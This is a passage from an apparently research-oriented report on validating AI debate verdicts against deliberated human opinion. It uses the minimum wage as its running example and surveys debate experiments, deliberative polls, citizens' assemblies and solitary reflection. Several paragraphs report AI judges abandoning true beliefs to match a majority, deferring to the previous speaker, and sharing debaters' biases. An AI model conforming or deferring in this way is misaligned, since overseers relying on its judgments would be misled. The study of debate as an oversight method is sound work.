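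The all-AI panels behaved differently, and their results may not apply to people. The researchers instructed some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. When all three judges on a panel were copies of the same model, those in the minority were about three times as likely to switch as those in the majority. Minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Forcing these panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven varied judges became more accurate during discussion, going from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges differed in both underlying model and demographic persona, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

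### What judges already believe

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debate about COVID-19, a topic on which many people have strong feelings. They screened 650 people and picked 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. They recorded an answer and their confidence, then went through three rounds with either two debaters or a single adviser, and could ask questions in each round. A session took about 11 minutes.

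Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with an adviser. Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. With an adviser, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0% among mainstream judges but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptical judges. Debate beat the adviser by 15 points among mainstream judges and by about five among sceptics, though the smaller gap could be chance. The sample was also small, since the same 68 judges produced all 896 sessions.

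Before the debate, researchers studying the minimum wage should likewise ask judges about their general outlook, such as how far they think government should regulate business. Otherwise an average could hide one group moving towards its deliberated opinion and another moving away from its own.

More time to check an answer does not necessarily undo a first impression. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct, saw GPT-4's answer and estimated again, then spent about 20 minutes researching online and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, though its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received research tips written by the model.

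The tips didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. In both groups, research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support for its answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits an existing belief, which here was that the AI was probably right.

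This main study did not test debate. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with an older model about similar questions, and half also read one short argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues stress that little can be concluded about longer debates from such simple procedures. Still, people did no better on average than the model alone in either experiment, and a study of debate needs to show that judges can do better.

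The finding also means that researchers should keep the quick verdicts from the people doing the extended deliberation. If those participants learn that most judges favoured $15 after the AI debate, or that the AI system itself favours it, they may spend the next month collecting reasons to agree. Their final opinion would then match the quick verdict partly because they started from that verdict. Researchers should also not tell the judges which side the AI system would take if someone asked it directly.

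### Debates on moral questions

Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of the 2026 experiments because a change in a judge's opinion would not show that the judgment had improved. They plan a separate study that measures things like bias and fairness. A few groups have already run debates on subjective questions, though with AI models as the judges, and each group had to measure something other than accuracy.

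In the 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues took 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and found out which side each of four AI models preferred. The models then debated one another, and a weaker model picked the winners. The researchers measured persuasiveness by counting wins and calculating Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate skill from results. All four models won more often when they argued for the side they preferred. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated arguments against the debater's own preference as clearer and more relevant.

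The researchers think the first result supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That seems too generous for moral questions. A debater's preference shows what its training led it to favour, and the judge, a product of similar training, may favour the same thing. The judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing, and the researchers themselves suspect that its prior beliefs explain much of this. If a judge and a debater share a bias about the minimum wage, the biased side will win and debate will appear to work.

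In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) measured neutrality by counting how often an AI judge called a debate a tie on questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and political controversies. On most kinds of question, the models took sides more often as debate judges than when they answered directly. Changing the debaters had little effect on how often a judge called a tie. In an initial test, GPT-4o seldom gave a neutral answer unless the instructions offered one. Neutrality is an odd standard for checking verdicts, since people may have good reason to take a side, but Radharapu and colleagues also compared some AI judgments, made without a debate, with the spread of human answers. The more consistently a model took one side, the less its answers resembled those of a divided public.

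Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models debate without a judge. The models discussed 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit community where people ask whether they were in the wrong, continuing on each one until they agreed or had completed four rounds. The study recorded how often models changed their verdicts, who followed whom, and which values they appealed to. When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas. When they took turns, it tended to go along with the verdict before its own. A developer who saw only one format would misjudge how firm the model's moral judgments are.

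Persuasiveness, neutrality and changes of verdict are worth recording. None of them shows whether people would stand by a verdict, so comparing the verdicts with deliberated opinion would still be useful.

### Why success on facts may not carry over

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. In one of their debates about supersonic aircraft, the debater with the true statement pointed out that the Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and its opponent had to argue that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed. A judge could settle that debate by checking one fact. In the minimum-wage debate, neither debater has to lie, so being good at catching lies gives a judge no advantage.

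Debate could still improve the factual half of a judge's answer. Researchers can measure this separately by giving judges the deliberators' factual quiz before and after the debate. If judges' scores improve but their policy ratings stay far from the deliberated opinion, the gap probably comes from how they weigh jobs against wages. If the scores don't improve, the debate may be failing to help judges get the facts right, the task where debate has the best record.

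Failures on factual questions probably carry over to value questions more readily than successes do. A judge who favours whichever debater spoke last, or who treats a failed search for counterevidence as proof, has no obvious reason to stop when the question is about fairness, where there is no answer key to check the verdict against.

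## Choosing a deliberative poll or a citizens' assembly

To check quick verdicts on the minimum wage, researchers need deliberated opinions on the same question. In a deliberative poll, people answer the question alone, discuss it together, and then answer it alone again. In a citizens' assembly, members work out recommendations together and vote on them. Quick verdicts are easier to compare with poll results, because a judge of an AI debate also answers alone. But an assembly gives people much more time, and its members can propose options that nobody offered them.

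### How a deliberative poll works

In a deliberative poll, organizers first ask a random sample, and where possible a control group, to rate a set of policies in a questionnaire. They then send the participants briefing materials and bring them together for a day or a weekend. Participants alternate between small groups, each with a trained moderator, and plenary sessions, where experts or politicians who disagree answer the groups' questions. At the end, everyone fills in the same questionnaire again.

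Some polls add another questionnaire on arrival, and Fishkin and Luskin describe one such poll, about Europe, in *The Academic debate*. Asking about the policies then would show how far people's views had moved before the discussion started, perhaps because they had read the briefing. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that in earlier experiments, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

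Participants in a deliberative poll answer private questionnaires rather than voting by a show of hands. This lets researchers study each person's opinion "free of social pressure to go along with the crowd", as Fishkin and colleagues put it. People may still feel that pressure during the discussion, but they don't have to defend their final answer to anyone.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* gives sample sizes from about 200 to 466, and some later polls have been larger. Organizers had run about 160 deliberative polls worldwide by 2025, when the lab held one for Pennsylvania voters (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025). Travel and hotels for several hundred people are a major expense, which organizers can avoid by holding the poll online.

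### America in One Room

One of these polls, America in One Room, included the $15 minimum wage. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants and a control group of 844.

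Participants arrived on Thursday afternoon and left after lunch on Sunday. They discussed each of the five issues in small groups, which averaged 13 people, and in a plenary session with experts. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, so one of each kind per issue would come to 15 hours. Half of that would be small-group discussion, or less than ten minutes per proposal, so a participant could spend only a few minutes of the weekend talking about the minimum wage.

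Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale, and most Democrats with an opinion were on the opposite side from most Republicans with one. The table shows some of the largest shifts, with the minimum wage for comparison.

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
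|---|---|---|
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 62% → 21% in favor | 15% → 5% in favor |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 66% → 88% in favor | 23% → 62% in favor |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 63% → 78% opposed | 79% → 40% in favor |
| Admit fewer refugees | 58% → 75% opposed | 65% → 34% in favor |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 89% → 95% in favor | 36% → 61% in favor |
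| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 82% → 59% in favor | 63% → 71% opposed |

The control group hardly changed its views over the same period, so the news can't explain shifts of this size. The two parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, was one of the exceptions. Support for it fell slightly in both parties, but more among Republicans.

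Democrats' support for the minimum wage increase fell by 23 percentage points. According to Fishkin and colleagues, Democrats worried about the cost of some of the economic proposals, and participants from different parts of the country raised concerns that a single national wage would ignore local conditions. An AI debate that covered only pay rises and job losses would miss the concern about local conditions. Researchers should check whether the debaters raised the considerations that moved the deliberators before treating a gap between quick verdicts and deliberated opinions as a failure of judgment.

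### What was left ten months later

NORC surveyed both groups again in July 2020, and 491 of the participants answered. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). These are the participants' averages:

| Issue | Before the weekend | At the end of the weekend | Ten months later |
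|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About 70% of the shift on immigration had disappeared, as had about 85% of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy (including the minimum wage). Only the shift on health care, which was small to begin with, remained nearly intact. After comparing these figures with the control group's, Fishkin and colleagues concluded that the long-term effects on policy opinions seemed to disappear.

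The researchers don't find this surprising. Participants went home to a bitter presidential campaign, their usual friends and news sources, and events that nobody had discussed in Dallas, and they forgot some of what they had heard. The researchers also argue that this doesn't matter for public consultation, which aims to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh.

It matters more for a reference standard, which should show what people would stand by. Suppose a participant rated the $15 minimum wage 8 before the weekend, 5 at the end of it and 8 the following July. She may have decided on reflection that the arguments were weak, in which case the final 8 is her considered view. Or she may have forgotten them, in which case the 5 is a better guide. Researchers could try to find out by reminding her at the follow-up of her last-day rating and the reasons she gave, then asking which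 rating she stands by. Some people would stick to their earlier answer to look consistent, so leaving half the participants without a reminder would help.

The weekend seems to have had a longer-lasting effect on voting. Shortly before the presidential election of November 2020, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. In the control group, 44.6% intended to vote for Biden and 40.8% for Trump, a gap of four points. Participants were also somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would vote for one of the two (91% compared with 86%).

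Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to what they call a civic awakening. Ten months after the event, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They also knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. They had shown no such gain right after the weekend, so they presumably learned this on their own. These changes help explain why more of them intended to vote. The link to support for Biden was mainly through the policy shifts over the weekend, which moved participants to the left on average. In the researchers' account, most of a participant's change of opinion about immigration or trade could fade and the participant could still become a more engaged voter.

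The 28-point gap exaggerates the effect, though, because the two groups differed from the start. The control group had five percentage points more Republicans and 11 points more people with no education beyond high school. Its average policy score was also 0.33 points more conservative, which is more than the 0.27 points the weekend moved participants. To adjust for these differences, the researchers predicted each participant's vote from their characteristics before the event. Participants with scores between 3 and 5 still favored Biden more than predicted. But the researchers estimated that the policy shifts over the weekend added only about two percentage points to Biden's support, compared with a raw difference of 15 points between the groups.

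For checking quick verdicts, the policy ratings are more useful than the effect on voting, because a vote for Biden is weak evidence of whether someone stands by their view of a $15 minimum wage.

Participants kept more of their opinion changes after a later event in the series. In June 2023, about 580 registered voters deliberated online about elections and voting, and the organizers surveyed them again about three months later. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study reports that support for letting people with felony convictions vote once released from prison rose from 50% to 65%, then fell to 58%. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%. Support for auditing a random sample of ballots rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there.

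On these proposals, participants kept between two-fifths and all of the shift. But the study lists policy changes that were still statistically significant after three months, so it may leave out shifts that reversed completely. Three months is also much shorter than ten, and no presidential election intervened. The British charity Involve says follow-up studies of deliberative polls tend to find that some changes reverse over time. Researchers who want a reference standard should therefore plan at least two follow-ups, perhaps after three months and a year.

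### How a citizens' assembly works

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia held the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform to consider how to elect its legislature. Organizers drew one man and one woman by lot from each of the 79 electoral districts and later added two Indigenous members, for a total of 161 people including the chair. *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the assembly's report, describes its work over the following eleven months.

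The assembly's members spent six weekends between January and March learning about electoral systems. Each weekend had about three lectures, and after each one they split into 12 discussion groups. In May and June, panels of members held 50 public hearings around the province and heard 383 presentations. The assembly also received 1,603 written submissions. In the autumn, members agreed that they wanted an electoral system with seats in proportion to votes, effective local representation and more choice for voters. They then designed two systems in detail and compared them.

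One of these was the single transferable vote (STV), in which voters rank the candidates in districts that elect several members. The other was a mixed system, which combines local representatives with seats that make the overall result more proportional. On a Saturday in October, members preferred STV to the mixed system by 123 votes to 31. The next day they voted 142 to 11 against keeping the existing system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins, and then 146 to 7 to recommend STV.

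That last vote amounts to 95% support, yet a fifth of the members had preferred the other new system a day earlier. Those who switched may have sincerely preferred STV to the existing system, or they may have wanted to show unity behind a decision the assembly had already made. A researcher could tell which if every member had privately rated all three systems before the first vote and after the last, as participants in a deliberative poll would. An organizer can add such a questionnaire to an assembly at little extra cost.

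An assembly can take more or less of people's time in total than a deliberative poll. America in One Room, a poll, took about 1,600 person-days (523 people for roughly three days each). The Irish assembly that considered abortion took about 1,000, with 99 members meeting for five weekends, while British Columbia's learning weekends alone took more than 1,900. But the poll's participants formed about 40 small groups, and researchers can check whether these moved in the same direction. Members of an assembly spend months listening to one another, so an assembly is closer to a single observation when judging whether a result would repeat. If one persuasive member talked the rest of British Columbia's assembly into STV, researchers could find that out only by running a second assembly.

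### Ireland's referendum on abortion

A famous argument for trusting assemblies is that Irish voters agreed with one. A 1983 referendum added the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution, which recognized "the right to life of the unborn", with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). Parliament asked a citizens' assembly, whose 99 members began meeting in 2016, to consider the amendment among other topics. The members spent four weekends on it and met for a fifth in April 2017 to vote by secret ballot.

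Members first voted on whether to retain the amendment in full, and a majority for doing so would have ended the process (Citizens' Assembly, *FINAL Ballot Paper 1*). They voted 79 to 12 against retaining it, according to the published results (Citizens' Assembly, 2017). They then voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than simply delete it, and 51 to 38 to let parliament make laws on abortion. The alternative, The Journal reported, was a constitutional provision dealing directly with abortion. Finally, 64% said that abortion without restriction as to reasons should be lawful, though most of these members wanted a limit of 12 or 22 weeks of pregnancy.

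Members accepted the draft wording of the first two ballots but revised the other two before voting. Letting people object to a badly framed question is a strength of assemblies, but it complicates a comparison with AI debate. A researcher who had already run debates on the draft wording would have quick verdicts on questions that nobody voted on. Researchers should run the debates after the members have settled the text.

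In May 2018, 66.4% of Irish voters approved replacing the amendment with a clause that lets parliament regulate abortion. In the assembly, 57% of votes were for this kind of clause, and 87% were against retaining the amendment in full. The assembly's 64% is closer to the referendum result, but it came from a vote on a different question, about when abortion should be lawful. About 90 people voted in the assembly, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around ten points.

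An exact match between the assembly's vote and the public's would still be weak evidence that the assembly had found what people would endorse on reflection. Most voters had followed a campaign but had not spent five weekends studying the question. If they reached the same answer as the assembly, deliberation may have made little difference, and an ordinary poll might have given the same result. The assembly's ballots record only members' final votes, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The two results also aren't independent, because the public voted on a change after the assembly had recommended one to parliament. The assembly and the voters could also have made the same error if Irish society as a whole was overlooking some consideration.

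### British Columbia's two referendums

British Columbia's voters voted twice on their assembly's recommendation. Elections BC (2005) reported that 57.7% voted for STV in the 2005 referendum, with a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. The proposal failed because the law required 60% of the vote. When the province asked again in 2009, support was 39.1%, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia.

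A researcher who used referendums to validate assemblies would have to conclude that most voters agreed with this one in 2005 and disagreed with it in 2009, although the assembly had deliberated only once. Something other than its deliberation must have caused the fall of almost 19 points. In 2005 voters answered yes or no to changing to STV, whereas in 2009, as the Political Database of the Americas records, they chose between the existing system and STV, with both named on the ballot. Four more years of politics and a new campaign had also passed. The totals don't show how much each of these contributed.

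The 2009 result does not show that the assembly was wrong either, because its members had studied electoral systems for months, while many voters had probably given the subject little thought. A better test would be to have a new random sample of voters study the same material and see whether they too preferred STV.

### What speaks for each form

| | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|
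| Answer | Each person's private rating | A collective recommendation, with vote totals |
| Change of opinion | The same people answer before and after | Researchers have to add their own questionnaire |
| Time on one question | Sometimes only minutes, if many proposals share a weekend | Several weekends or months |
| Evidence of repeatability | Dozens of small groups to compare | One large group, unless organizers run a second assembly |
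| Options | Organizers fix them in advance | Members can reject, rewrite or add to them |
| Effect of allowing only two options | Hides the strength of opinions and any support for a compromise | Discards options that members worked out, and can make the order of votes matter |

A deliberative poll is the better choice for the minimum wage, provided that organizers spend the weekend on one or two proposals rather than 47. They can ask each participant the exact question used in the AI debate and compare their ratings directly with the judges' ratings. An assembly makes more sense when it is unclear what the options should be, or when people need weeks of study to understand them, as with electoral systems. Its organizers should still collect private ratings.

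### Cutting the question down to two options

Reducing deliberated opinions to yes or no, to match the two sides of a debate, can hide a large change. In Dallas, Democrats who began by rating the $15 minimum wage 10 out of 10 ended with an average of 7.2. Most of them would presumably still have chosen yes over no. If the judges of an AI debate also said yes, the two procedures would appear to agree, even though deliberation had weakened the participants' support. Researchers should keep the full ratings and convert them to yes or no only as an additional comparison.

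A choice between two options can also leave out a third that would beat both. Suppose that after deliberating, 40 people out of 100 most want $15, 35 most want to keep $7.25, and 25 most want $12. If the only choices are $15 and no change, and 15 of the 25 pick $15, it wins by 55 to 45. But $12 would beat $15 by 60 to 40, because everyone who wants no change would prefer the smaller increase. It would also beat no change by 65 to 35, because everyone who wants $15 would prefer $12 to nothing. An AI debate between $15 and no change could therefore match deliberated opinion exactly and still lead a developer to choose $15 when most people would prefer $12.

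British Columbia's assembly dealt with this by comparing its options in pairs, and researchers could do the same with debates. For the minimum wage, they would run separate debates on $15 against $12, $12 against no change, and $15 against no change, each with its own judges, and have the deliberators rate all three. If the deliberators propose an option nobody anticipated, such as a minimum wage that varies with local living costs, researchers need to run new debates that include it.

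## Choosing long individual reflection instead

People can also deliberate alone. The judge who sided with the $15 minimum wage after a three-minute debate could take home a folder of evidence and answer the question again two weeks later. This structured individual reflection costs less than a deliberative poll or a citizens' assembly because it doesn't require a hotel, a moderator or a group of participants, but there is surprisingly little evidence that it improves moral judgment.

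### Why leave out the group

Even with private questionnaires, some participants in a deliberative poll may shift their views to fit in with their small group. Someone who reflects alone doesn't face this pressure, and has no facilitator who might steer the conversation or let one talkative participant take up most of the time. However, whoever compiles her folder of materials can still steer her.

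Individual reflection also suits a developer who wants to know what a particular judge would endorse. The idealized adviser that philosophers describe is a better-informed version of the same person, so a group of other people is a poor substitute. The statistical analysis is also simpler, because a hundred people who reflect separately give researchers a hundred independent opinions, which an assembly of the same size can't.

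The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this kind of thinking "deliberation within". Ralston (2010), in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*, describes it as imagining how each option would turn out, weighing the alternatives and taking other people's points of view. Goodin was concerned that the citizens of a large country can't all talk to one another, though each can imagine what the others would say. He did not want to abolish group discussion. *Sortition and the need for Internal Deliberation* (2015), a blog post about what randomly selected citizens should do, goes further and argues that "talking is bad and imagining is good", though the experimental findings behind it were only tentative.

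The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people who think alone mostly find reasons for what they already believe, and that they reason better when others push back. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason*, they treat morality as a special challenge because, on moral questions, solitary reasoning might work better than it does elsewhere, or reasoning of any kind might be too weak to change people's minds.

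### A two-week protocol

There is no standard procedure for reflecting alone, but researchers could ask each participant to do the following:

1. On the first day, rate the sentence "Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15" from 0 to 10. If the participant has just judged an AI debate, her rating after the debate can serve as this first answer.
2. Over the next few days, spend about three hours reading a balanced dossier, which gives equal space to the cases for and against. Half the participants read the case for the increase first.
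3. Write down the best reasons on each side, including how the increase would look to a hotel cleaner, a restaurant owner and a worker who loses their job.
4. Leave the subject alone for a week.
5. Reread the written reasons, rate the sentence again without looking at the first rating, and explain the new one.
6. Look at both ratings and say whether the second is one to stand by, and what might change it.

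Writing for both sides makes it harder to spend two weeks building a case for one. The break lets the influence of a vivid story from the debate fade. The final question matters because a rating doesn't show how settled a participant's view is. A participant who moves from 8 to 5 might say that she is now confident a smaller increase would be better, or that she no longer knows what to think. Researchers should not treat these as the same result.

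Some people will change their answers over the break for no particular reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and to rate them again six to eight days later. Participants had nothing to study in between, yet 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. When most participants came back for a third round, those who had changed an answer before were more likely to change again. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas.

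The protocol therefore needs a control group that rates the sentence on the same two dates and does nothing else. If 20 out of 100 participants switch sides after reflecting, but so do 14 out of 100 in the control group, reflection may explain only about six of the 20 changes. People have probably heard more about the minimum wage than about runaway trolleys, so they may switch sides less often than this.

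Writing down reasons may also push answers in a particular direction. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. A participant who does the writing exercise might give more weight to the principle that full-time work should pay enough to live on, but not to forecasts of job losses. Researchers could test for this by having some participants skip the exercise.

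### Does more thinking help with facts?

Researchers can measure whether extra time improves answers only on questions whose right answers they know. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. They hoped to train AI systems to predict people's slow judgments from many fast ones and fewer slow ones. A developer who relies on quick verdicts similarly assumes that a fast judgment is a good enough guide to a slow one.

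Participants estimated quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, or judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. They gave a probability each time, and could go online only for the political statements. The time limits were short:

| Task | Fast answer | Extra time for a medium answer | Extra time for a slow answer | Maximum total |
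|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | 15 seconds | 60 seconds | 180 seconds | 4 minutes 15 seconds |
| Political fact-checking | 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 360 seconds | 8 minutes |

The slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They measured accuracy by squared error, so giving a true statement an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The slow answers' average error follows from one of the benchmarks, a model that predicted everyone would give the right answer with complete confidence. Because this model's predictions were always the truth, its error in predicting the slow answers equals their own error, which was 0.216 on estimation and 0.242 on political statements. On the political statements, people who had up to eight minutes to think and do research scored only slightly better than if they had always answered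 50%.

"Slow" here meant minutes, and participants could stop early, so some slow answers took less than 30 seconds. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought's description of the project, gives five hours as the time a slow judgment could take. The results therefore provide little evidence about what two weeks with a dossier would do. Evans and colleagues recommended that future studies use harder tasks, on which answers improve gradually with more work. But confident fast answers were less likely to change, which gives some support to the idea that judges' most confident verdicts are the ones they will keep.

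Some researchers worry that people who think longer about politics only find better excuses for their party's position. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested this with real headlines, some true and some false, that favoured either Democrats or Republicans. Participants first had seven seconds to judge whether a headline was accurate while memorizing a pattern of dots. They then judged it again with no time limit.

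With more time, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. Throughout, they were more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics, but thinking longer did not increase this bias. These results are encouraging for the factual half of the minimum-wage question. But a separate group that gave only one unhurried answer did better in some cases than the people who had answered quickly first. On headlines that went against their politics, people who had given a quick answer seem to have stayed too close to it. A judge who has just given a verdict on the minimum wage may do the same.

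More time can also entrench mistakes, as it did when Recchia and colleagues' participants checked an AI system's answers online.

### Does it help with moral questions?

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether reflection reduces order and wording effects. The encyclopedia article on reflective equilibrium cites this study. Its participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

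In one scenario, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that sends it towards one person instead. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into its path. When participants saw the switch scenario first, 24% gave the two actions the same moral rating, and when they saw the push scenario first, 45% did. Wording had an even larger effect when participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among the philosophers, 79% took the risk when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when the same options described how many would be saved.

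Neither philosophical training nor the instructions to reflect made these effects detectably smaller. Reflection did change people's judgments. Across the switch and push cases and a similar pair, 39% of those who had to reflect gave both actions the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But question order still influenced those who reflected. A change of mind after reflection is therefore not evidence that the new view is free of the old biases. In a dossier on the minimum wage, "two in every hundred workers would lose their jobs" and "98 in every hundred would keep them" could lead careful readers to different answers, so researchers should give each version to half the participants.

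Participants given the instructions typically spent only 98 seconds on the first boxcar scenario, though this was about twice as long as the others spent. But many of the philosophers had already spent years on such questions, and 40% said they had a stable opinion on these issues before the study. The order effects were no smaller among them, although the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. This surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who still suspected that some level of expertise would protect people. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on a philosophy blog, later work has confirmed their findings.

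In a more encouraging experiment from 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene had participants read about consensual incest between adult siblings, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one when people had time to think, which is how reflection ought to work. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two attempts to repeat this with larger samples of Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to consider the argument. Among the first 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor the extra time made a difference. Among the next 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no larger for those who had time to think. The original effect may not exist, or it may appear only in certain groups or settings.

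People may also resist moral arguments however much time they have. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had participants choose between two options in moral dilemmas, then consider reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Reasons against it led to slightly more changes of mind than reasons for it, but in every group most people kept their original decision. Participants also rated the reasons that supported their decision more favourably. This is a problem for the protocol's third step, where a participant can write out the case against her view and find it unconvincing just because she disagrees with it.

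If people seldom change their minds, quick verdicts will nearly always match deliberated opinions. Suppose 90 out of 100 judges keep their verdict on a $15 minimum wage after two weeks of reflection. The debate may have drawn out values they already held, or they may have spent the two weeks defending their first answer. To find out, researchers could randomly assign another group to reflect for the same two weeks without seeing a debate or giving a first rating. If 60% of the judges favour $15 after reflecting but only 45% of the other group do, and each group has a few hundred people, the debate or the first answer probably influenced the judges' final opinions.

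### How much does discussion add?

None of these experiments gave people days to study a real policy, as a citizens' jury does. A citizens' jury is a smaller version of a citizens' assembly, usually with 12 to 25 members. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied when members of an Australian jury changed their minds. The twelve jurors considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Queensland rainforest. They answered a survey at the start, after the information phase, and after the formal discussion. Their attitudes changed much more during the information phase than during the discussion.

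If that holds generally, an organizer who wants informed opinions may get most of the benefit from the briefing and could skip the group. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, found a similar pattern in three Scottish juries on wind farms. Researchers surveyed the jurors four times, and in all three juries the information phase changed opinions most. The juries met in places with an existing wind farm, a planned one or none, and each jury's makeup affected how far and in which direction opinions moved.

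But the information phase was not solitary. Over the four days, the Australian jurors visited the road together and questioned technical experts and local residents (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005, *Deliberation in the Wilderness*). Thompson and colleagues point out that this phase of a jury also includes informal conversation. Jurors who know they will soon have to discuss the question may read more carefully than they would alone. Information also came before discussion in each jury, so discussion could produce only the changes in opinion that the information had not already produced.

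However, information alone hardly changed opinions in the earlier experiments that Fishkin and colleagues mention. *Citizen participation in a deliberative poll* (2007) describes a poll on a bill of rights in which exposure to information did not predict whose attitudes changed. A dossier may have little effect unless people can ask questions about it or have a reason to take it seriously.

For the minimum wage, researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first would study the dossier alone. The second would also study it alone, but could send written questions to economists who disagree with each other and read their answers. The third would have the same dossier and economists, plus a weekend of small-group discussion. If the first two groups gave much the same ratings as the third, developers could do without the weekend. If only the second group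 matched the third, developers could still skip the weekend but would need to pay for the economists.

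## Recruiting people who represent the population

Most people invited to deliberate decline. Organizers of a citizens' assembly usually write to thousands of randomly chosen people or households. They then select a panel from the volunteers, using quotas to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Some members drop out before the end. Those who remain may therefore hold different views on the minimum wage than the population does.

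### How many people accept

Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, examined 343 events in an OECD database that reported how many people accepted. The median acceptance rate was 4%, and nine in ten events had a rate below 11%. The table shows their figures for several assemblies, plus rates for two others from different sources. The Climate Assembly UK rate comes from Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, and the rate for a Brussels transport panel is calculated from numbers in The Living Library's *Invited But Not Selected*.

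| Event | Share who volunteered |
|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK | 2.9% (1,715 of about 60,000) |
| An assembly in Belgium | 3% |
| Brussels transport panel | 4.7% (377 of 8,000) |
| Two assemblies in Ireland | 7.5% and 10% |
| An assembly in Bologna, Italy | 17.5% |
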